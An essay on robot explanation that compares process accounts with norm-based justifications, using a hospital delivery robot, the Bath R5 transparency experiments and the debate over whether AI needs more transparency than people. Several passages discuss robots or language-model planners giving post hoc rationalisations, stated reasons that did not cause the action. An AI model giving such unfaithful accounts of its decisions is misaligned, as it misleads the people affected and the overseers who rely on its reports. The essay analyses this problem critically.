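# Should a robot reveal how its decisions are computed, or answer with the norms it follows?

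## What a robot can say when asked why it acted

Robots increasingly deliver supplies in hospitals, drive on public roads and move about in offices and homes, among people who did not build them. When a robot does something a bystander dislikes, the bystander may ask why, and the robot's designers must decide beforehand what sort of answer it should give. Researchers mostly discuss two sorts. A *process account* describes the computation behind the decision, including the inputs, the options the software compared, their scores, the thresholds and the steps of the plan. A *norm-based answer* cites a rule or value that the action supposedly follows. A robot can often give either answer about the same act, and the two may give different reasons for it.

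Suppose a hospital robot is carrying urgent medicine at night. It takes the shortest route, which passes a ward during quiet hours, and its motors wake a patient, who asks why it came that way. The robot chose the route using a planner, the part of its software that compares possible courses of action. The planner adds 2 points for every minute of delay and 5 points for making noise outside a quiet ward, then picks the route with the lowest total. The direct route scores 5 because it involves noise but no delay. A detour around the ward avoids the noise but takes four minutes longer, so it scores 8.

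The robot could tell the patient the scores, 5 against 8, or it could answer, "Urgent medicine comes before quiet hours." Most people would probably prefer the second answer. It is short, hospital staff would endorse the rule, and the medicine was urgent.

The planner has no input for cargo, so the robot would have woken the same patient to deliver a load of laundry. If the detour had taken only two minutes, it would have carried a penalty of 4, and the robot would have taken it even with the urgent medicine on board, which is not what the rule requires. The second answer may still be true as a statement about what hospital robots ought to do, but it is false of this robot because the rule had no part in its choice.

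The case is only slightly simplified. Six delivery robots at MedStar Washington made 13,800 stops in the first half of 2019, carrying medications and linens, according to *robots make rounds*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges. Robots can also plan around noise, at least in the laboratory. *ANAVI* (Jain, Veerapaneni and Bisk, 2024) describes a model trained to predict from a panoramic image how loud a robot will sound to a listener elsewhere in the building, so that a planner can weigh noise against travel time. In one trial, the direct path ran close to the listener and took 32 seconds, while a quieter path behind a partition took 46 seconds.

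### Explanation, justification and reasons

An *explanation* is an account of why an action happened, whether or not it was right. A *justification* is an account of why an action was right or acceptable, whether or not that reason caused it. The hospital robot's scores explain its route, but they don't show whether 5 points is a reasonable weight to give a sick person's sleep. The rule about urgent medicine offers a justification. In ordinary English, "Why did you do that?" can be a request for either, and a tired patient is unlikely to specify which.

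Philosophers draw a related distinction between normative and motivating reasons. A *normative reason* counts in favour of an act, whether or not the agent acted on it. A *motivating reason* is the consideration that moved the agent to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. If a corrupt minister introduces the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, the company's profit is her motivating reason, though it does not justify the tax.

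A planner has no motives in the ordinary sense, so a robot's "motivating reasons" can only be the considerations that made the difference in the computation. For the hospital robot, that was the four minutes of delay, at 8 points. The urgency of the medicine was a normative reason for the direct route, but it was not an input to the planner. Some facts explain an action without being either kind of reason, as the encyclopedia also points out. Suppose an engineer had set the noise value to 5 where a colleague would have chosen 9. At 9 the robot would have taken the detour, so the engineer's choice helps to explain why the patient woke up. But that choice was neither a reason in favour of the direct route nor one of the things the planner compared.

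How the robot chose its route may matter even if the route was right. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) distinguish the rightness of an act from the *fittingness* of an agent's response to a situation. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly, while someone who gives the same sum because most doctors have brown eyes does not, even though the money does as much good. The hospital robot falls somewhere between these donors. Saving time is relevant to whether to hurry with medicine, so the delay charge is at least a crude stand-in for urgency. But the planner gives four minutes the same value whether the load is medicine or pillowcases.

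The rule that the robot cited is a *norm*, a rule that a community expects its members to follow and can blame them for breaking. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), co-written by the psychologist Bertram Malle, explains that norms guide people's actions, help them predict one another and establish who is responsible for what. People also know when they may break a norm, the article says, for instance when another overrides it. "Urgent medicine comes before quiet hours" is such a case. The robot admits that it broke a norm but appeals to a stronger one, which is part of why the reply answers a complaint so well. That appeal also makes the falsehood more serious, because it leads the patient to think that the robot weighed the ward's quiet against somebody's medical need.

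A *post hoc rationalisation* is a reason produced after a decision, with no guarantee that the reason influenced it. For example, a hospital robot's speech module might receive the finished route, search a list of hospital rules for one that fits, and read it out. All its answers are post hoc rationalisations, including those that name a good rule.

An answer is *faithful* when the reasons it cites made the difference to what the system did. One way to check is to remove the cited reason and see whether the action changes. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to self-driving cars in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* If a car's stated reason for changing lanes is a fallen tree, the car should keep to its lane once someone has edited the tree out of the camera image. The hospital robot's rule fails this test because the robot acts the same way when the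 medicine is swapped for laundry. Its scores pass because the robot takes the detour instead if the noise charge rises above 8 or the detour is shortened to two minutes.

The scores can pass and still be a poor answer for the patient. The review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) observes that an explanation drawn from a planner's internal model helps only a listener who knows that model intimately. Anyone else would learn almost nothing from "5 against 8".

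### How robots make choices, and what each method leaves to report

What a robot can truthfully answer depends on how it chooses. Most designs use one of four methods or some mixture of them.

Robots with explicit rules can explain their actions most easily. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) describes a shopping robot whose user wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot has a rule to buy everything the user wants and a stronger rule against stealing. It can afford only one of the items but could physically walk out with both. When the user asks why an item is missing, the robot can cite the rule against stealing. This answer is faithful because that stored rule excluded the plan to take both items.

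Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows how software can assemble such an answer. A BDI agent (for belief, desire and intention) keeps its goals in a tree, together with the conditions under which each option is open. Winikoff's example agent wants coffee. It can get poor free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, get decent free coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, if she is in, or buy good coffee from a shop. Suppose it fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. To explain why it fetched the card, the program works up the tree from that action and collects the goal it served, the conditions that held or failed along the way, and the preferences that decided the remaining choices. The full explanation has six items, including that Ann was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the question is why it fetched its own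 card instead of a colleague's, the answer has only two items, that it had a card and that it prefers using its own. The program takes all of these items from the structure that produced the behaviour. But when Winikoff tested the explanations on people, a full one was in some situations worse than none.

The hospital robot uses *weighted costs*. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, work with a similar machine, an indoor robot that trades travel time against collisions and against intruding on private areas. Its planner minimises a sum of the form

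C = k₁Q₁ + k₂Q₂ + … ,

where each Q is a quantity such as minutes or expected collisions and each k is the weight on it. For the hospital robot, C is 2 times the minutes of delay plus 5 times the number of quiet wards it disturbs. Sukkerd and colleagues turn such sums into sentences by comparing the chosen route with a rejected one: what the alternative would improve, what it would worsen, and the verdict that the gain is not worth the loss. On that pattern the hospital robot would tell the patient that it could have spared the ward by taking the detour, that this would have added four minutes, and that it judged the quiet not worth the delay. This is still a process account, and a faithful one, in words that a patient can follow. What it lacks is any reason why quiet should be worth so little. A designer chose the weights, and the planner stores only the numbers.

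A planner of this type can cite a norm faithfully if its designers have made the norm one of the terms in the sum. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that explains the choices of a ship's collision-avoidance planner, which uses seven separate costs. The program compares the chosen course with an alternative and reports the cost on which the chosen course does better by the widest margin. (For the hospital robot, it would report delay, where the direct route is 8 points better.) One of the ship's costs is for departing from the international rules on preventing collisions at sea, and when that cost shows the widest margin, the program reports the number of the rule. The program composes the explanation after the planner has finished, but the explanation is not a post hoc rationalisation, because the planner used that cost in choosing the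 course.

The hospital's engineers could similarly set a penalty of 2 points a minute for delaying medicine and 1 point a minute for delaying laundry. The four-minute detour would then add 8 points when the robot carries medicine and 4 when it carries laundry. The penalty for noise is 5, so the robot would take medicine past the ward and laundry around it. "Urgent medicine comes before quiet hours" would then be a roughly faithful explanation, though the robot would still choose a two-minute detour when carrying medicine.

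Some robots combine rules with softer preferences. The navigator in *WHY* (2017) first applies a few strict rules, such as keeping a minimum distance from obstacles, in a fixed order. Simple components called Advisors then influence its choice among the remaining actions. One favours long steps, for example, and another favours unfamiliar places. The robot builds its answer from the comments of the Advisors responsible for the choice.

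An engineer can read much less from a *learned policy*. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually arrives at a policy, a mapping from situations to actions that earns as much reward as possible over time. Other policies learn by imitating human demonstrations. Google DeepMind's current robot policy, which Parada (2026) introduced in November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Such a network need not contain any stored rule about quiet hours or any separate penalty for noise. Knoks and Slavkovik note that an agent trained on human feedback can offer no real justification beyond the uninformative "it maximized the reward". Experimenters can still examine the inputs, the outputs and the training record, and they can change an input to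 see how the action changes. A hospital could establish in this way that cargo makes no difference to the route, but that would be a finding about the robot that someone has to obtain by experiment.

The last method is to have a *language model plan*, sitting above the motor controls and deciding which tool to use or which robot should do what. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), for example, presents a system that orchestrates tools and coordinates several robots. Because a language model can write out a plan and its reasons before anything moves, this design leaves the richest record of any described here. The record often mentions norms already, but it is hard to know whether to believe it. Foutter and colleagues, who study driving policies that reason in words, distinguish *functional* reasoning, which improves performance, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects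 how the policy really selects its action. A policy can write a consistent chain of reasons before it moves and still compute the movement along a path that bypasses them. Foutter and colleagues count such a chain as post hoc rationalisation.

### Three views and four questions

The first view is that robots should reveal how they compute their decisions, so that people can see what actually produced a choice, even if it reflects badly on the robot. The second is that robots should answer with norms, because a person who objects to an action wants to hear why it was acceptable. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) defend a third view for social robots in *Explaining in Time*. They argue that a robot may cite norms, but only those it used to make the decision, because its answers must reflect its real decision process. On this view, the hospital robot may not give urgent medicine as its reason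 until its planner takes account of cargo.

The views differ on four questions. The first is how often the norms that robots state match what caused their decisions, and whether anyone can tell. The second is how each kind of answer affects trust and blame. Justifications can restore trust, but a designer should want *calibrated trust*, which rises and falls with the system's reliability. A soothing falsehood about medicine could raise trust in a robot that will wake the ward again for laundry. The third is which answer lets nurses, patients and other road users predict what the robot will do next and work around it. The fourth is who is owed which answer, since the woken patient, the hospital's engineers, an accident investigator and a court may each need something different.

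## First view: the robot should show how it works

Joanna Bryson, Andreas Theodorou and Robert Wortham, who worked together as computer scientists at the University of Bath, make the fullest case that a robot should show how it works. They argue that a robot is a manufactured product whose software somebody wrote, so its decisions need not be a mystery, and the people around it should be able to inspect them. They also think people badly need this, because it is easy to mistake a machine that moves and reacts for something with a mind.

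### The Principles of Robotics

The view goes back to a meeting in September 2010, when two British research councils brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences to discuss robots. The group drafted five rules and published them online in 2011. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprints them with commentary. The rules tell people how to design, sell and use robots, unlike Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which tell robots how to behave. The second rule makes humans, not robots, the responsible agents. Under the fifth, people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. The fourth forbids deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users and adds that robots' "machine nature should be transparent."

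The commentary on the fourth rule is mostly about toys. An owner who has grown fond of a robot companion might pay extra if the manufacturer claimed that the robot had needs or desires. To prevent this, the group wanted anyone who owns or meets a robot to be able to "lift the curtain", a phrase from *The Wizard of Oz*. They suggested modest means, such as a bar code on the robot or a register where a parent could look up what it does.

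The woken patient might learn from a bar code what kind of robot had come past, but not why it came that way. In *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) pointed out that online documentation might satisfy the fourth rule as written, although some users would never find it or understand it. They call a robot transparent if a user can ask at any time, not only after an accident, for an accurate and understandable account of its abilities, its goals and its progress towards them, what its sensors are picking up, how reliable it is, and anything unexpected that has happened.

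Supporters of this view want robots to show how they work because of what people otherwise believe about them. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) recalls that the academics at the meeting held by the EPSRC and another research council agreed that the greatest moral hazard of robots was their charisma, together with people's eagerness to invest their own identity in them. One of Bryson's examples is an owner who hires a house sitter so that the robot won't be lonely. A graver worry is that a company or a government could present a robot as responsible for harm that people caused. If a car smashes into your house, you can trace its owner from the number plate even when the car is empty, and Bryson thinks the same should be true of a robot.

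Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, suggest that people make this mistake naturally because they evolved to interpret other people and animals, and they apply the same habits to machines, where those habits may not work. Even babies of six and a half months attribute goals to a humanoid robot's movements, so culture alone can't explain the habit. A somewhat inaccurate picture of a robot does no harm if people can still predict the robot well enough, but a badly wrong one can mislead them or get them hurt.

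Some roboticists object that a robot meant to relieve loneliness has to deceive people to work. Bryson thinks experiments should answer this question, but doubts the claim because people become emotionally involved with characters they know are fictional. Bryson's position had not changed by March 2023, when an update to the same essay recommended the AI principles that fifty nations signed in 2019, describing them as essentially the five British principles in a slightly different order.

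### Watching a plan run

The Bath group tested its ideas on R5, a small, cheap robot on tracks that searches a space for people, as a rescue robot might after a building collapse. R5 follows a *reactive plan*, a ranked set of drives, rather than scoring alternative routes as the hospital robot does. Each drive consists of a goal, the steps for pursuing it, and a condition for acting on it. The robot acts on the highest-ranked drive whose condition currently holds, and it interrupts what it is doing when the condition for a higher-ranked drive is met. Wortham and colleagues list six drives for R5.

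| Drive | Condition that releases it | What R5 then does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | It is close to an obstacle and is not busy confirming that it has found a person | Shuts down for a fixed time to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The current in the motors reaches a threshold | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | It is moving but its head is not scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
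| Detect Human | It has travelled some way since it last found a person, there is an obstacle ahead, and its heat sensor responds | Moves and flashes coloured lights, to get the person to move about in front of it |
| Emergency Avoid | Its corner sensors pick up a nearby obstacle | Reverses a little and turns towards the clearer side |
| Roam | It is not sleeping | Drives around, steering past obstacles |

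Sleep heads the list although its priority starts out very low, because it climbs steadily until the robot has slept.

When R5 approaches somebody's legs while roaming, its heat sensor responds. Detect Human has priority over Roam, so the robot stops roaming and starts flashing its lights. If it then jams against a table leg, the current in its motors rises and Protect Motors takes over.

R5's planning software, Instinct, sends a message over wifi whenever part of the plan runs, succeeds or fails. A program called ABOD3 draws the plan as a tree of labelled boxes and briefly lights up each box when the planner calls it. A developer can follow the lower branches to the sensor reading that set off an action. Members of the public see little more than the drives, because a reactive planner may make thousands of calls a minute, too many to follow. A later version for mobile phones shows the drives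 beside the robot in the camera picture, and the user can tap one to see the steps beneath it. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had a robot announce its choices of behaviour aloud, for places where a screen is impractical.

The live display's messages come from the same software that selects the action, which is a strong reason to think they are faithful. In The Conversation's *How to design trustworthy robot butlers*, Wortham asked for the mechanism to be built into the robot's low-level code, "so it has to tell it like it is". A speech module that searches for a suitable rule after the action is chosen lacks this connection.

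The designers chose the labels, though. Warmth near an obstacle triggers Detect Human, and Wortham and colleagues acknowledge that an animal would also trigger it. A viewer who sees "Detect Human" light up can tell which part of the plan is running, but may wrongly conclude that R5 can recognise people.

Designers also have to decide how much to show. *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction* describes a study that recruited 85 people and used scenarios in which a robot folds and moves clothes, sometimes making errors. Short, real-time explanations scored highest for transparency, ahead of detailed ones given only when the robot changed its plan. Privacy also limits what a robot should show. Theodorou and colleagues warn that if a robot's sensor data and internal state are retrievable, hackers and companies could collect them. On a hospital ward, even a display of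 the robot's cargo might reveal what medicine someone takes.

### The R5 experiments

For the first experiment, Wortham and colleagues made a five-minute video of R5 moving around a pen containing various objects and a researcher. Of the 45 people who watched it, 23 saw a version that included the ABOD3 display, with the drives lighting up in time with the robot's behaviour, and 22 saw only the robot. The researchers had matched the groups as closely as they could, mainly by gender and number of programmers. Nobody explained the display to the viewers.

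Afterwards the viewers described in their own words what the robot's task was, why its lights flashed and what the person in the pen was doing. One researcher, who did not know which video each viewer had seen, gave each answer 2 points if it was accurate, 1 if it was partly accurate and 0 if it was wrong or missing, for a maximum of 6. Viewers were also asked why the robot stopped every so often, but they understood the question in different ways, so the researchers left it out of the score.

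The second experiment used the robot itself. Over three days at a science centre in Bristol, 55 adult visitors sat beside the pen and watched R5 for at least three minutes before answering the same questions. A large monitor stood at the front, and the researchers switched the display on for some periods and off for others.

| | Video, no display | Video with display | Live, no display | Live with display |
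|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of description (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said that they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said that the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of its intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The gain in accuracy is large. If the display made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the video experiment would occur by chance less than once in a hundred tries (p = 0.0065), and one as large as in the live experiment would be even rarer (p = 0.0013). The maximum score in the live experiment is unclear. The researchers reworded the question about stopping and counted it this time, which should raise the maximum to 8, but their table still gives the scale as 0 to 6.

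The display also made R5 less puzzling to the visitors in Bristol, and nearly nine in ten said they understood what it was trying to do. In the video experiment, the display barely changed the share of people who said this. About two thirds of those who saw the plain video believed they understood the robot's objective, but the group as a whole earned less than a third of the available points. Without the display, many people overestimated how much they understood.

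Even with the display, viewers missed a good deal. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016), an earlier report on the video experiment, quotes viewers with science or engineering degrees who had seen the display. One thought R5 was making a 3D map and might be about to throw something into a bucket. Another thought it was aiming for a black spot in a picture. In *Using Other Minds*, a 2018 doctoral thesis that added larger online experiments, Wortham found that accuracy never rose above 59%.

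Speech worked about as well as the screen in Wortham and Rogers's first experiments. But in the thesis, speech also made people who watched the robot on video much more confident that they understood it, and Wortham suspects that talking robots may deceive us more easily than silent ones. When Wortham put a simple bee-like cover on the robot, people found it more intelligent and more likeable, although it behaved almost exactly as before. The cover also drew their attention away from the display.

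Wortham and colleagues had expected that people who could see the mechanism would be less inclined to describe the robot in mental terms, but more of the video viewers said that R5 was thinking when they had the display (p = 0.050). The researchers guess that people assume moving around a room is easy and are struck by how much planning it takes. The difference among the live visitors was small enough to be chance, as were the differences in rated intelligence in both experiments.

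*Improving Robot Transparency* (Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) complicates this further. In this later study, 45 people watched R5, about half of them with the phone version of the display. On five-point scales, those with the app rated the robot as more alive (3.27 against 2.39) and friendlier (3.77 against 3.17), but they were no more likely to say that it was thinking. Several people without the app called the robot "he", while nobody with the app did. Twenty people in each group answered whether they would trust a robot like this in their home, and 17 with the app said they would, against 11 without it. Rotsidis and colleagues suggest that the app users could see that R5 had no recording equipment, but one app user whose answers they print thought that it was "occasionally taking pictures".

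Learning how a robot decides does not always make it seem more alive. In Theodorou's doctoral thesis, *AI Governance Through a Transparency Lens*, participants saw an autonomous vehicle as more mechanical once they had learned, after an incident, what it had based its decision on. The display for R5 helped people understand what the robot was doing, but it did not reliably stop them from seeing it as alive or as thinking. The R5 result is a problem for this view, which started from the danger of mistaking robots for minds.

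The experiments don't show which kind of answer is better, because they compared the display only with no explanation. No group heard a norm or a plain sentence such as "This robot looks for people". Viewers could also have earned some of their marks by reading the labels, since "Detect Human" lit up whenever the lights flashed. Nobody inside or outside the pen had a complaint about anything R5 did.

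### Moral language and the people behind the machine

A robot that answers with norms sounds as though it has weighed them, and some critics think designers should avoid giving this impression. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) find none of the reasons researchers have given for building robots that reason about ethics convincing. Much of their argument also applies to how a robot should answer a complaint, though that is not their subject.

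They object above all to the word "moral", because using it encourages users to believe that a robot may care about them or have feelings. That could help sell robots, but it sets up a deceptive relationship. They think engineers are usually trying to make robots safe, and nobody calls a lawn mower ethical because it has a guard over its blades. They also argue that a machine doesn't need a moral role just because lives are at stake. The program Corti, for example, listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and passes what it finds to the operator, who still makes the decision and is responsible for it. They cite earlier critics, including Bryson, who wanted responsibility to stay with humans, and they call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

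Supporters of this view worry that the hospital robot's answer, "Urgent medicine comes before quiet hours", sounds like the robot's own judgement of a hard case. The engineer who set the noise penalty at 5 points made that judgement, and the answer doesn't mention the engineer.

But explicit norms can make a design easier to trace to the people behind it. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, 2020) distinguishes implicit ethical agents, whose software contains no explicit ethics, from explicit ones, which use ethical knowledge or reasoning to decide. The hospital robot is at most an implicit agent. It accounts for sleeping patients with one number in a sum, and an inspector would need to understand the planner to find it. If the hospital had written a rule into the planner that urgent medicine may pass a quiet ward and laundry may not, the inspector could read the rule, ask who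 approved it and have it changed.

This does not require anyone to treat the robot as responsible. One contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), a set of replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, describes such machines as morally sensitive tools, whose morality lies "entirely in our eyes and hands". The robot's answer could reflect that by telling the patient whose rule it is, as in "The hospital's rule is that urgent medicine comes before quiet hours". This answer would still mislead the patient if the robot's planner contained no such rule, because nobody would have applied it to the route.

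### Whether the act was right, and what to show when nobody wrote the plan

A display of the plan doesn't show whether the robot acted rightly. R5 goes to sleep only when it is close to an obstacle, because a robot asleep in the middle of the floor might trip somebody. That reason would be a good norm-based answer to the question "Why did it stop over there?" But Wortham and colleagues give the reason in their paper, and the plan contains only the condition about the obstacle, so somebody watching the display wouldn't learn why the condition is there.

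In the Bath group, Wortham and colleagues treat understanding a robot as separate from verifying its behaviour. Rotsidis and colleagues write that the goal is enough information to ensure that humans are accountable, not complete comprehension. On this approach, the patient who sees "5 against 8" learns that somebody valued an undisturbed ward at 5 points, and can complain about that. The hospital must then justify the number, because the hospital can change it.

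This reply is fair as long as the patient can reach somebody who will answer. At night there may be only the robot, and the patient can't follow up on two scores with no name attached. So the reply depends on the fifth principle, about finding the responsible person, at least as much as on the fourth. Designers could also store their purposes in the plan, so that tapping Sleep would bring up the line about tripping. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson considered software that would turn a plan into sentences, and noted that it would work only if the plan held enough information to explain.

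The other difficulty is that R5 is a very simple robot. Its drives fit on a phone screen because people wrote them, and Rotsidis and colleagues say the fixed hierarchy of priorities makes such plans easy to draw and audit. A learned policy may not contain any list of drives to display. A screen could show the numbers changing inside the network, but the patient would not understand the robot any better.

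Theodorou and colleagues respond to worries about opacity by arguing that people, by definition, author AI, so it "needs never be the kind of mystery evolution provides us". This is only partly true of a learned network. People choose its structure, training data and reward, and others can ask them to account for those choices. But nobody wrote the steps that lead from a camera image to a movement.

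Designers can still keep a written plan at the top and put learned skills underneath it. The Bath architecture separates the plan from the library of behaviours it calls on, so they could add a trained grasping network to the library without changing the display. An observer would learn from the display that the robot was reaching for a cup because its drive to fetch drinks outranked its drive to roam, but not why its fingers closed where they did.

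Much of what Theodorou and colleagues ask a robot to show, including what its sensors have picked up and how reliable it is, does not depend on a written plan. Rudaz and Licoppe, in *Should robots display what they hear?*, study a conversational robot that publicly displays the output of its speech recognition. Someone who asks such a robot for tea and sees the word "key" on its screen knows at once that it misheard, even if they know nothing about the network that processes speech.

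The patient's question is harder to answer this way. If a learned network had chosen the route past the ward, a display of its inputs might include both the medicine and the time of night, but only an experiment would show whether either affected the choice.

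## Second view: the robot should answer with norms

The patient whom the hospital robot woke may not care which inputs a network used, and on the second view the patient is right. Someone who objects to an action wants to know whether it was acceptable, and a good reason can settle that no matter how the machine chose the action. Most philosophers who argue this way were thinking of loans, parole and medical treatment, where software often advises a person. Some of their arguments don't work for a robot that acts by itself.

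### People are opaque too

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, start from a comparison with people. Nobody asks a judge or a loan officer to reveal the mental process behind a decision, and neither could. A loan officer may have judged the applicant by their clothes in the first few seconds. A judge may settle on a fair outcome and then look for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's opinion of a witness, although that opinion may rest on little more than the witness's manner.

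People can supply practical reasons, the considerations they offer to justify an action, and these are usually short. Someone who spent months choosing a career will explain the choice in a few sentences, probably by naming one factor out of three or four and saying why it mattered most. Zerilli and colleagues think official decisions have the same form, with weightier content.

In 2018, a House of Lords committee wanted to rule out any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could generate a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of deep neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues object that this is a double standard, because no human official could pass such a test, and that it could keep out more accurate software.

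They base their account of what machines should offer instead on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining and predicting what a thing does. From the *physical stance*, we use physics and chemistry. From the *design stance*, we ignore the physics and consider how the parts work together, like a child who knows what each button on a video recorder is for. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent and explain its behaviour by its beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday night, we say that she spent too much last week and is saving for a house, and a list of her brain states wouldn't help us explain it, even if we could get one.

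We can describe the hospital robot from each of these stances. From the physical stance, current flowed through its motors and turned its wheels. From the design stance, its planner added up penalties and picked the lower total. From the intentional stance, the robot wanted to deliver its load quickly and believed the detour would take too long.

Zerilli and colleagues want machines to answer at the intentional level. They add that everyday explanations follow the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxims, which are roughly to say only what you believe, what is necessary and what is relevant. A robot that tells a patient "5 against 8" breaks the last two.

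This argument supports using plain language, but not answering with norms. Zerilli and colleagues cite four kinds of explanation for a car insurance quote as a model of good practice. One lists the factors that raised or lowered the customer's predicted risk, such as age and trips at night. Another gives a change that would have altered the result, for example that the customer would have qualified for the cheapest tier if they had done 10% or less of their driving at night. The other two describe how similar customers fared. The first two still describe the decision process, though in everyday words, and none of the four gives a rule that would make the quote fair.

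For example, the hospital robot could say "I would have gone round the ward if that had taken only two minutes." Under this argument, it could also say "I wanted to save time", but not "Urgent medicine comes before quiet hours", because it had no belief, even in Dennett's thin sense, about what it was carrying. Grice's first maxim counts against that last answer.

### Replies to the double-standard argument

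Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to three lines:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give grounds for rejecting both premises. Against the first, they argue that some machines can't even match a person's ability to give reasons. Dennett allows an intentional explanation only where it makes a system's behaviour reliably predictable. They imagine a neural network that looks for dogs in pictures. It has 1,200 inputs, each giving the colour of one pixel, and it combines them into quantities such as

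x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅.

A quantity like this may decide whether the network reports a dog, but it corresponds to no everyday belief. We might learn that the network would have reported a dog if one pixel had been blue, but that is little help with the next picture. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a system a proper black box and conclude that we can explain it only from the design stance. Other software can approximate the network in familiar terms, but nobody can check whether the approximation matches what the network computed.

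A follower of Dennett could answer that the formula doesn't matter. The intentional stance requires a description that predicts behaviour, even if it doesn't match any quantity inside the machine. If a driving policy reliably brakes for pedestrians, we can say that it wants to avoid them, whatever its network computes. According to Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Zerilli has since proposed a similar test, in which a machine's stated reasons are good enough if they predict its outputs at least as well as people's stated reasons predict what those people do. A learned robot might pass this test for some of its behaviour and fail it for the rest, and we could only find out by testing it.

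Günther and Kasirzadeh's case against the second premise is stronger. They cite the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The system that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on a single sensor. When that sensor sent a false reading, the system pushed the nose down. Described from the intentional stance, the system believed the aircraft was going up and decided to correct this. That account is accurate, but it is useless for preventing another crash because it leaves out the dependence on one sensor.

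We sometimes need design-level explanations of people too. When a neurological disorder makes somebody shout obscenities, the disorder explains the shouting better than any belief or desire. But Günther and Kasirzadeh point out that we can rarely explain human behaviour this way, because we understand little of how the brain produces beliefs and intentions. Engineers, by contrast, can inspect and change most machines. This control makes people more responsible for what machines do than for what other people do, so by default they should ask more openness of machines. Other considerations can outweigh this default, such as the benefits of a powerful system that nobody can yet explain.

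Hill grants the first premise and disputes only the second. Even if as much is hidden in people as in machines, the hidden processes may differ. Those in human beings evolved slowly, are much the same in everyone and have a long record, so we know roughly what they will and won't produce. Those in AI systems vary with the training data and goals, and they change quickly. Hill's extreme example is a system that turns the universe into paper clips because it has found a strange way to follow its instructions, which no human official would do. A more ordinary worry is that software will produce new forms of racial bias, hidden in new ways. Hill denies that this wariness is a double standard, because we should be just as wary of a new kind of human being whose hidden processes were as unfamiliar.

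Hill's point also applies outside the paper clip example. If a hospital porter wakes a patient and says that urgent medicine comes before quiet hours, the patient can reasonably assume that the porter wouldn't have woken them to deliver pillows, because porters who cite that rule generally understand its purpose. The patient may assume the same about the robot if it gives the same explanation, but that assumption would be false.

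Peters adds that giving a reason changes what people do next. A porter who has cited the rule will feel some pressure to follow it, and colleagues will complain if they see the porter taking laundry past the ward the next night. So even if the porter made the reason up afterwards, it may guide later decisions. A separate program that explains a black box has no such effect on it. Peters imagines a system that predicts whether convicts will reoffend. The system relies on ethnicity, but because ethnicity and age are correlated in the records, the explanation program reports age instead. That explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. Peters thinks that people frequently live up to the reasons they give. Weakness of will can stop them, though, so Peters doesn't claim that people are always more transparent than machines.

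### Justifiable AI

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), writing in *Ethics and Information Technology*, defend the most ambitious version of the second view. They argue that a machine that can justify its decisions doesn't need to be transparent at all, and their argument doesn't depend on whether people are opaque. People usually want transparency for the sake of something else: fair procedures, a chance to plan ahead, grounds for challenging a decision, or trust. Muralidharan and Savulescu claim that justification serves each of these at least as well.

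They use *transparency* to mean that people can scrutinise how the algorithm works, and *justifiability* to mean that the algorithm helps people understand why its decision is correct, if it is. A decision is correct when it meets the standards that apply to it. They call the facts that make it correct its correct-making features. For a medical treatment, these might be that it suits the patient's priorities and that the evidence supports the forecast. The standards need not be moral. Those for a plan to stack containers in a shipyard might concern weights and schedules.

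A good track record is not a justification in this sense. If a parole board tells a prisoner that its psychiatrist is extremely reliable at predicting who will reoffend, the prisoner will still want to know how they could still be a danger.

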